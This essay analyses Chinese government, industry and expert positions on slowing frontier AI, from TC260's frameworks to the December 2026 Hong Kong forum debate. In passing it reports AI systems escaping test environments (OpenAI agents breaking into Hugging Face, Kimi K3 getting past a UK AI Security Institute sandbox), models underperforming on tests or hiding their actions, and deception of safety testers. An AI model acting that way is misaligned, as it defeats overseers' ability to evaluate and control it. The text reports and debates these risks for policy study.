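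One of those members, CAICT, is a research institute under the industry ministry. In February 2026 it published a new version of its AI safety benchmark, which now covers self-awareness, deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Two of its employees had signed the scientists' Shanghai statement seven months earlier. The dialogue may have encouraged the change, or CAICT may have sent the two employees there because it was already working on the subject.

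According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. If regulators shared that judgement, they would have little reason to consider a stopping rule yet. Events in the summer of 2026 may have changed some minds.

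### Where the shared wording came from

Some phrases in Chinese policy resemble those in the scientists' statements, but this does not prove that the scientists put them there. The first version of TC260's framework came out six months after the Beijing red lines, and both mention AI that copies itself and seeks power. But these ideas were already common in AI safety research. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside evaluators had tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. TC260 also included self-awareness, which is not among the Beijing red lines, so it must have drawn on other sources.

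TC260 copied version 3.0's list of measures for keeping AI under human control almost exactly from Xi Jinping's speech in July. The Politburo had already called for some of these measures, "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", after a study session on AI in April 2025.

Zheng Nanning was the expert who briefed the Politburo at that session. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI. He is not known to have signed any of the appeals or dialogue statements. A scientist with such concerns therefore had direct access to the leadership and could have raised them without the signatories' help. It is not publicly known whether he discussed loss of control with the Politburo.

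Singer and colleagues are more inclined to credit the signatories. They think a 2025 speech by Xi suggests that the people around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. Such influence is plausible for the general idea of catastrophic risk, since Yao, Xue and Fu all have access to officials, but less plausible for any particular clause. Foreign practice may also be a source. An expert told China Daily that version 2.0 responded to international "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good", which are much vaguer than anything the signatories proposed.

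The best case for direct influence is CnAISDA's launch document. Its call for ways to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" closely follows a passage in the Beijing statement, which Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had all signed. The same people probably carried the wording from one text to the other. This is the weakest kind of success, however, because they were writing for a network they led.

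Accidents may have changed the later texts more than any appeal did. The examples of misbehaviour in version 3.0 come from incidents and tests. A regulator who had read about the Hugging Face break-in would have had reason to mention models that escape their test environment, even if no Chinese scientist had signed an open letter. None of these possible influences has led to a rule that halts development.

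### What companies have done

Leading Chinese technology companies opposed the pause in 2023. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, dismissed the letter calling for it and has argued that failing to develop AI would be the greatest danger. SenseTime and Alibaba both unveiled large language models within three weeks of the letter, although the proposed pause did not cover models that weak.

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. He expected AI to develop in three stages, ending with self-iteration, in which it would improve itself and surpass people. NBC News treated the announcement as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI, according to a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown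 University (*China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025).

Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had signed the industry's safety commitments nine months before Wu's speech. Its goal of building superintelligence did not break them, because they put no limit on capability. A month after the speech, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the superintelligence statement, which would set such a limit by banning what Alibaba had just adopted as its goal.

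In 2026 the companies talked more about safety, mainly that of open-weight models. At the Wuzhen summit a DeepSeek engineer, Gao Xi, conceded that releasing models openly could increase the risks. He said his colleagues were addressing this partly by restricting some of the open models' abilities, according to *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026), a report by the state outlet Guangming Online (光明网). Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, agreed, adding that a developer cannot repair every copy of an open model and that other people can remove its safeguards. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued at the same summit that only open source could make AI available to everyone.

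A company gives something up when it deliberately releases a weaker model, so Gao's remark is better evidence of restraint than a general promise of safety. But the remark only concerns what outsiders may use, and DeepSeek could keep the full model for its own research.

Zhipu's record is the most mixed. It has backed both the Seoul commitments and the campaign for red lines, but did not publish thresholds by the Paris deadline. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that the company was releasing a new model, GLM-5.3, in stages. The scientists in London had asked for delayed releases five months earlier, but OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, so Zhipu could have got the idea elsewhere. In July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

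The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot is not known to have paused its work as a result, and no Chinese rule required it to.

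## Arguments among Chinese experts for and against slowing down

Chinese experts' disagreement about slowing down is mostly about which side bears the burden of proof. Zeng Yi argues for restraint because nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence safe. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, Gao Wen and the AI scholar Gong Ke argued that development should continue, with restrictions on particular kinds of systems and stricter safety rules. Xue Lan shares some of Zeng's worry but proposes red lines rather than a halt. Other experts suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to keep China behind, or doubt that AI will ever be more than a tool.

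### Zeng Yi on the missing evidence

Zeng has made much the same case since 2023, and MIRI's memo quotes three versions of it. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. In an interview published in March 2024, he said a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. On 29 April 2026, on a panel about the existential threat of AI with Xue Lan and the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said science offered neither evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk.

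These remarks fit together as an argument in four steps:

1. A superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that they could not count on correcting it after a mistake.
2. It would have no reason of its own to protect them.
3. Nobody has a method for making it safe, and finding one may take decades.
4. Developers should therefore hold back until somebody has a method.

Zeng stated the second and third steps, and his comparison with ants implies the first. He has been much more cautious about the fourth. In his *People's Daily* interview in January 2026, he said only that it was better to slow down a bit. If a method is decades away and companies may build superintelligence much sooner, slowing down a bit would not be enough. Zeng may think superintelligence will take longer than the companies expect, or he may have asked for as much as he thought he could get.

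An opponent can accept that the evidence is missing and still reject the conclusion, since nobody can prove that a machine is safe before it exists. Engineers have usually learned to make machines safe by building them and correcting their faults. Zeng's first step answers this objection, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still correct them.

Dario Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about control. This view is harder for Zeng to answer. If Amodei was right, a long halt could also delay finding the method Zeng wants. But this supports building slightly stronger models and studying them carefully, not building a superintelligence. The first superintelligence would still differ from every model researchers had tested.

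MIRI quotes only a sentence or two from each occasion, so Zeng's sentence on the Sanders panel could have led up to a call for a halt or for more safety research. A joint slowdown would need at least one effective agreement, and Xue said on the panel that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

### Andrew Yao on deception

Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," according to MIRI, and he called for attention to existential risks.

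Safety tests are unreliable if a model can deceive its testers, and regulators will put the most trust in the results when the deception works best. One remedy would be tests that do not depend on a model's honesty, such as examining its internal workings.

Yao's claim that models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough goes further than the evidence. China's national AI safety framework of September 2026 describes models that deliberately performed worse on tests or hid what they had done, so some models can deceive. But something must also push a model towards deception. Training can do this if developers reward a model for passing tests and deception is the easiest way to pass. Higher intelligence would then make the deception more skilful, but better training might prevent it.

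Yao is concerned about deception, which researchers can study in existing models. If they learned to detect it reliably, he would have less reason to support a prohibition. Zeng would still have reason to support one because he is concerned about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Detecting a superintelligence's hostile goals would not give it a reason to protect people or give people a way to stop it.

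Other worried scholars call for cooperation without mentioning the pace of AI development. In an excerpt quoted by MIRI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

### Xue Lan on brakes

Xue Lan has more direct access to the government than most of the scholars in this debate. The Carnegie Endowment calls him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. On 19 August 2026 he appeared on the television programme *Liang Shuo* with Yang Yudong, editor-in-chief of the business news outlet Yicai. Yicai summarised their conversation in *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* ("As AI races ahead, how do we hit the brakes?", 2026).

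They were especially concerned that recursive self-improvement could become uncontrollable once AI crossed a critical line. Yang asked how to build a braking mechanism. Xue suggested red lines as technical standards, similar to international safety rules on nuclear non-proliferation. He had also signed the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks, which Yicai describes as a call for a "safety brake" (安全刹车).

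A call for brakes is different from a call to stop now, because a driver wants brakes in order to drive fast safely. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, evident in Yicai's own summary, which is that much about AI is unknown, whereas people know what nuclear weapons do. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium against an agreed limit, but nobody has a similar measure of how close a model is to improving itself without help. Governments would therefore have to set a limit before they knew where the danger began.

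Xue was hopeful that companies could cooperate. He recalled that in the 1990s rival chipmakers such as Samsung and Intel did basic research together and then competed on products. This is a good precedent for sharing safety research but not for slowing down, because the chipmakers kept making faster chips.

### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts responded most directly to the calls for a slowdown at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum on 2 December 2026. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays two days earlier.

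The South China Morning Post reported the debate on 3 December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives a full summary of its report, and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds a longer quotation from Gao. Both rely on the same newspaper, so their agreement does not confirm its account. The speakers were senior experts and did not announce government policy, although Kanchwala's headline calls them "Chinese Leaders".

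Gao, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives.

Gao's first point is persuasive for minor concerns, since a country that stopped development over every possible harm would never build anything. It is less persuasive for the danger Zeng describes, because a small chance of extinction could outweigh large benefits. Gao would need to argue that the chance is negligible or that safeguards can deal with it, and does neither in the published remarks.

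Gong directs the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He wanted developers to report incidents, and he compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation.

Markets are the weakest part of Gong's proposal. A company that releases a dangerous model gets the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm, so competition may push every company to go faster than any of them would like. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu described this pressure in a blog post on 13 September, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expected AI to match his skill at writing kernels, the low-level code that runs efficiently on AI chips, within six months to a year. He felt he had no choice but to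 keep working, because if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same". *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by American employees, makes a similar point about competition but calls for governments to help slow the race.

Gong's aviation comparison could lead to stricter rules than China now has. An airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash, as China's did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. An AI regulator with the same powers could keep a model off the market until its developer had proved it safe.

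The comparison with aviation works less well for training and testing. An unfinished aircraft in a hangar harms nobody, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and one of them had not been released. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Reporting incidents would help AI developers in the same way, as long as people could recover from the first serious incident.

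Xue, who moderated the session, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. This is a problem for both Gao and Gong, because restricting only certain systems, as Gao wants, depends on recognising them in time, and the evidence Gong wants to follow may arrive only after a model has crossed a limit.

The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. They also saw room for China and the United States to cooperate. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an accident and which incidents each side must report, so that their new channel for AI incidents would work. Gao said cooperation would speed up AI progress, so his reasons for supporting it were very different from those of someone who wants a joint slowdown.

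### Gao's exception and the red line on self-improvement

Gao's exception, as reported, covers systems that could exceed their design or change their own objectives. It overlaps with the red line on self-improvement that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, which forbids a system from improving itself, or building a successor at least as capable, unless humans both approve and assist. But Gao's exception leaves out building a successor, the case that matters most to people who fear recursive self-improvement.

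| Case | Would Gao's exception apply? | Does it cross the Beijing line on self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A model starts training a successor that nobody asked for | Yes, because it exceeds its design | Yes |
| A company builds a model to do all its AI research, and a manager approves each training run | Apparently not, because the model does what its designers intended | Yes, because people approve but do not assist |
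| A model changes its own goals without becoming more capable | Yes | No |
| Researchers build a stronger model with some help from AI | No | No |

In the second case, a company would deliberately hand over its research to AI. Gao's exception would allow this as long as the model kept to the plan, even though each new model could be much stronger than the last. The exception therefore guards against AI that departs from the plan, but does little to limit how fast AI improves while following it.

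The scope of Gao's exception also depends on what "original design limits" means, because AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. If every unplanned ability counted as exceeding the design, the exception could cover most frontier models, far more than he seemed to want. If only written limits counted, a company could avoid the restriction by setting generous ones.

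Xue's warning applies here too. To identify a system capable of rewriting its goals before it does so, regulators would need tests during training and a margin for error. Gao's exception would then closely resemble the early-warning thresholds that scientists proposed in Venice. In the published accounts, Gao does not propose any tests or say who would order a developer to stop.

### The suspicion that slowing down serves the United States

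Many Chinese critics of calls for a slowdown argue that it would preserve the American lead, that the people proposing it want this result, and that China should therefore reject it. These critics do not discuss whether AI is dangerous.

Chinese experts who suspect the motives behind calls to slow down can cite Amodei and Anthropic, who say openly that they want China to stay behind in AI. In his September essay, quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" to America and everyone else. Stan reported that he also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Anthropic had made the same case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, writing that democracies must lead in AI and that America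 should avoid "squandering our advantage".

Some analysts also suspect a commercial motive. According to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Anthropic made an earlier appeal on 4 June, warning that AI might be able to improve itself within two years and calling on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. A few days before, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing alone proves little, since investors might well dislike a company that planned to develop its products more slowly.

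Analysts who spoke to Global Times in September made a better point by judging the American companies on their conduct. They noted that the companies were speeding up their work on computing power, new models and planned share sales.

The companies have since partly answered this point by slowing some of their work. According to Faisal, Amodei disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to protect its model weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". These delays are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but they are short, and a company also benefits from fixing its own security.

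#### Who would gain from a slowdown

The answer depends on who slows down. Chi Zhang, a manager at Alibaba's cloud business, told a conference in 2026 that China was only "100 days behind" the United States in frontier AI, although it still lagged in computing power. The South China Morning Post (2026), which Alibaba owns, reported his remark. An executive selling Chinese AI services has reason to make the gap sound small, but the figure is useful for a rough comparison:

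- If American companies alone observed the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November, they could lose most of a 100-day lead.
- If both countries slowed down equally, the lead would remain about the same.
- If American companies slowed down a little while export controls slowed Chinese ones a lot, the lead would grow.

This explains why writers in the two countries criticize Amodei's plan for opposite faults. The headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) assumes something like the first case, while the Chinese critics assume the third. The plan could produce either result, depending on how well the export controls work.

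A defender of Amodei could answer that the controls make a slowdown possible, because a company can take time for safety only when it has a large lead over its rivals. This is reasonable for Americans, but it gives China no reason to cooperate, since the same controls that would give China the benefit of a safer American laboratory would also weaken Chinese industry.

#### Weak points in the suspicion

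Amodei may be right about the danger even if he wants to keep China behind, though that motive would be a reason to check his evidence more carefully. Chinese experts who don't share his interests have reached similar conclusions. Zeng had warned of extinction more than three years before the September essay, and the Hong Kong panellists agreed that self-improvement was already an issue.

In the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China. If both racing ahead and slowing down count as containment, no US decision about the speed of AI could show that the experts were wrong.

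Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, made a better version of this argument, observing that the last three American administrations had different priorities but all treated China as their main competitor in AI. The claim covers nearly a decade of policy, and a change in policy could disprove it.

Experts quoted in another *Global Times* article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), argued that even the winner of the AI race could not escape the technology's risks. They were criticizing the United States, but the argument applies equally to China. If they are right, China also has a reason to accept limits on its own companies, provided that American companies accept them too.

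The American scholar Jeffrey Ding has questioned the premise that makes the United States and China fear each other's lead. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argued from the history of more than ten technologies that they take a long time to affect national power. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, more through communication, transport and logistics than through spectacular weapons. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months matters little, and both countries would lose little by slowing down. Ding conceded that AI might be different, especially if recursive self-improvement speeds it up, which is also the scenario in which a slowdown would matter most.

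#### What would answer the suspicion

The terms of a proposal could settle doubts about Amodei's motives in a way that his own statements could not. A plan that set the same capability limit for every laboratory would be harder to describe as containment, especially if the United States negotiated it separately from export controls. American companies could also offer to accept inspectors from both countries. The most convincing offer would be to relax some chip controls in return for verified Chinese restraint, since China would then gain something from slowing down. Amodei instead wants the controls tightened before democracies approach authoritarian governments.

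China has also built institutions without its rivals. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the new WAICO, a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation, had 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Each group would probably suspect the motives behind an agreement that began in the other.

### The view that superintelligence is remote or AI only a tool

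Someone who considers superintelligence impossible or very distant has no reason to slow down because of it. Gong made a similar claim in Hong Kong, saying that AI was an engineering system built by people and not an uncontrollable natural force. But building AI does not guarantee that people can control it. People also build financial markets, which still crash when nobody wants them to.

Some scepticism is about large language models in particular. In 2023 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the repeated development of foundation models "a tremendous waste of social resources", as the Jamestown Foundation reported. He thought developers should build many applications on a few large models. His advice would have meant fewer training runs, but his reasons were economic, and it would have suited Baidu, which already had a large model.

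Tang Shiqi (唐士其, 2026), the dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, wrote in the magazine *Qunzhong* in August that AI already surpassed the strongest human minds in logic but was still far behind people in creativity. He added that it lacked morality, emotion and a sense of beauty. He concluded that people could still guide AI and use it as an assistant, partner and constructive critic.

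Tang did not claim this advantage would last. If human feelings are only chemical reactions and nerve signals, he wrote, AI should in principle be able to feel what people feel. He also thought AI mirrors human thought, including the deception, hatred and war in human history, so its relationship with people would be dangerous until people treated one another better. Yet he warned against simply prescribing a path for AI's development. His remedy was moral improvement, which would take much longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023 and does not give developers specific steps to follow.

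Whether AI is a tool also depends on how people use it. A hammer is a tool because it does nothing when nobody holds it, but an AI agent can choose its own intermediate steps for hours and may do harm along the way, even if it has no wishes or feelings. The case for slowing down therefore depends less on whether AI is conscious than on whether people can predict and interrupt what it does.

Other scholars accept that AI will be extremely powerful and conclude that China must hurry. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China had to reform its innovation system or risk a decline in power that could even affect its leverage over Taiwan. This closely mirrors Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead. People on both sides who believe that the loser of the race loses everything will find it hard to slow down, however dangerous they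 think AI is.

### What experts can say in public

Political limits on public debate in China make it harder for experts to call for Chinese companies to stop, because that would contradict the Party's priorities. An expert who says that development is paramount repeats those priorities and risks nothing, so Gao's slogan is weak evidence of his private opinion. His exception is slightly better evidence because he could have left it out, although it also fits the leadership's official concern about loss of control.

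Writers sometimes mention the limits on what they can publish. In his post, Liu imagined that AI might lead to communism, with much higher living standards for everyone, or to a future in which a few technology companies control most resources. He cut short his description of communism because he was "worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". The post, which also includes his gloomy remarks about the AI race, went viral anyway. He worried that censors would object to the politics, not to the discussion of AI safety, which suggests that he considered the dangers of AI the safer topic.

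The state outlets Xinhua and the overseas edition of *People's Daily* both covered the Hong Kong forum, but neither mentioned the calls for a slowdown or quoted Gao, Gong or Xue. They mainly quoted the opening speeches, on subjects such as education and Hong Kong's role as a bridge to the world. This may be because reporters at such events often cover the officials and hosts and skip the panels. Censorship is a less likely explanation, because Gao's remarks fit the Party's line well.

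Nobody on the panel is reported to have defended a slowdown. Only three speakers are named, including a moderator, so this could reflect whom the organisers invited as easily as a consensus. Zeng's remarks on the Sanders panel show that a Chinese scientist can say in public that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. An expert who agrees with him and also wants Chinese laboratories to stop training would take a further political risk by saying so, and may talk about red lines instead.
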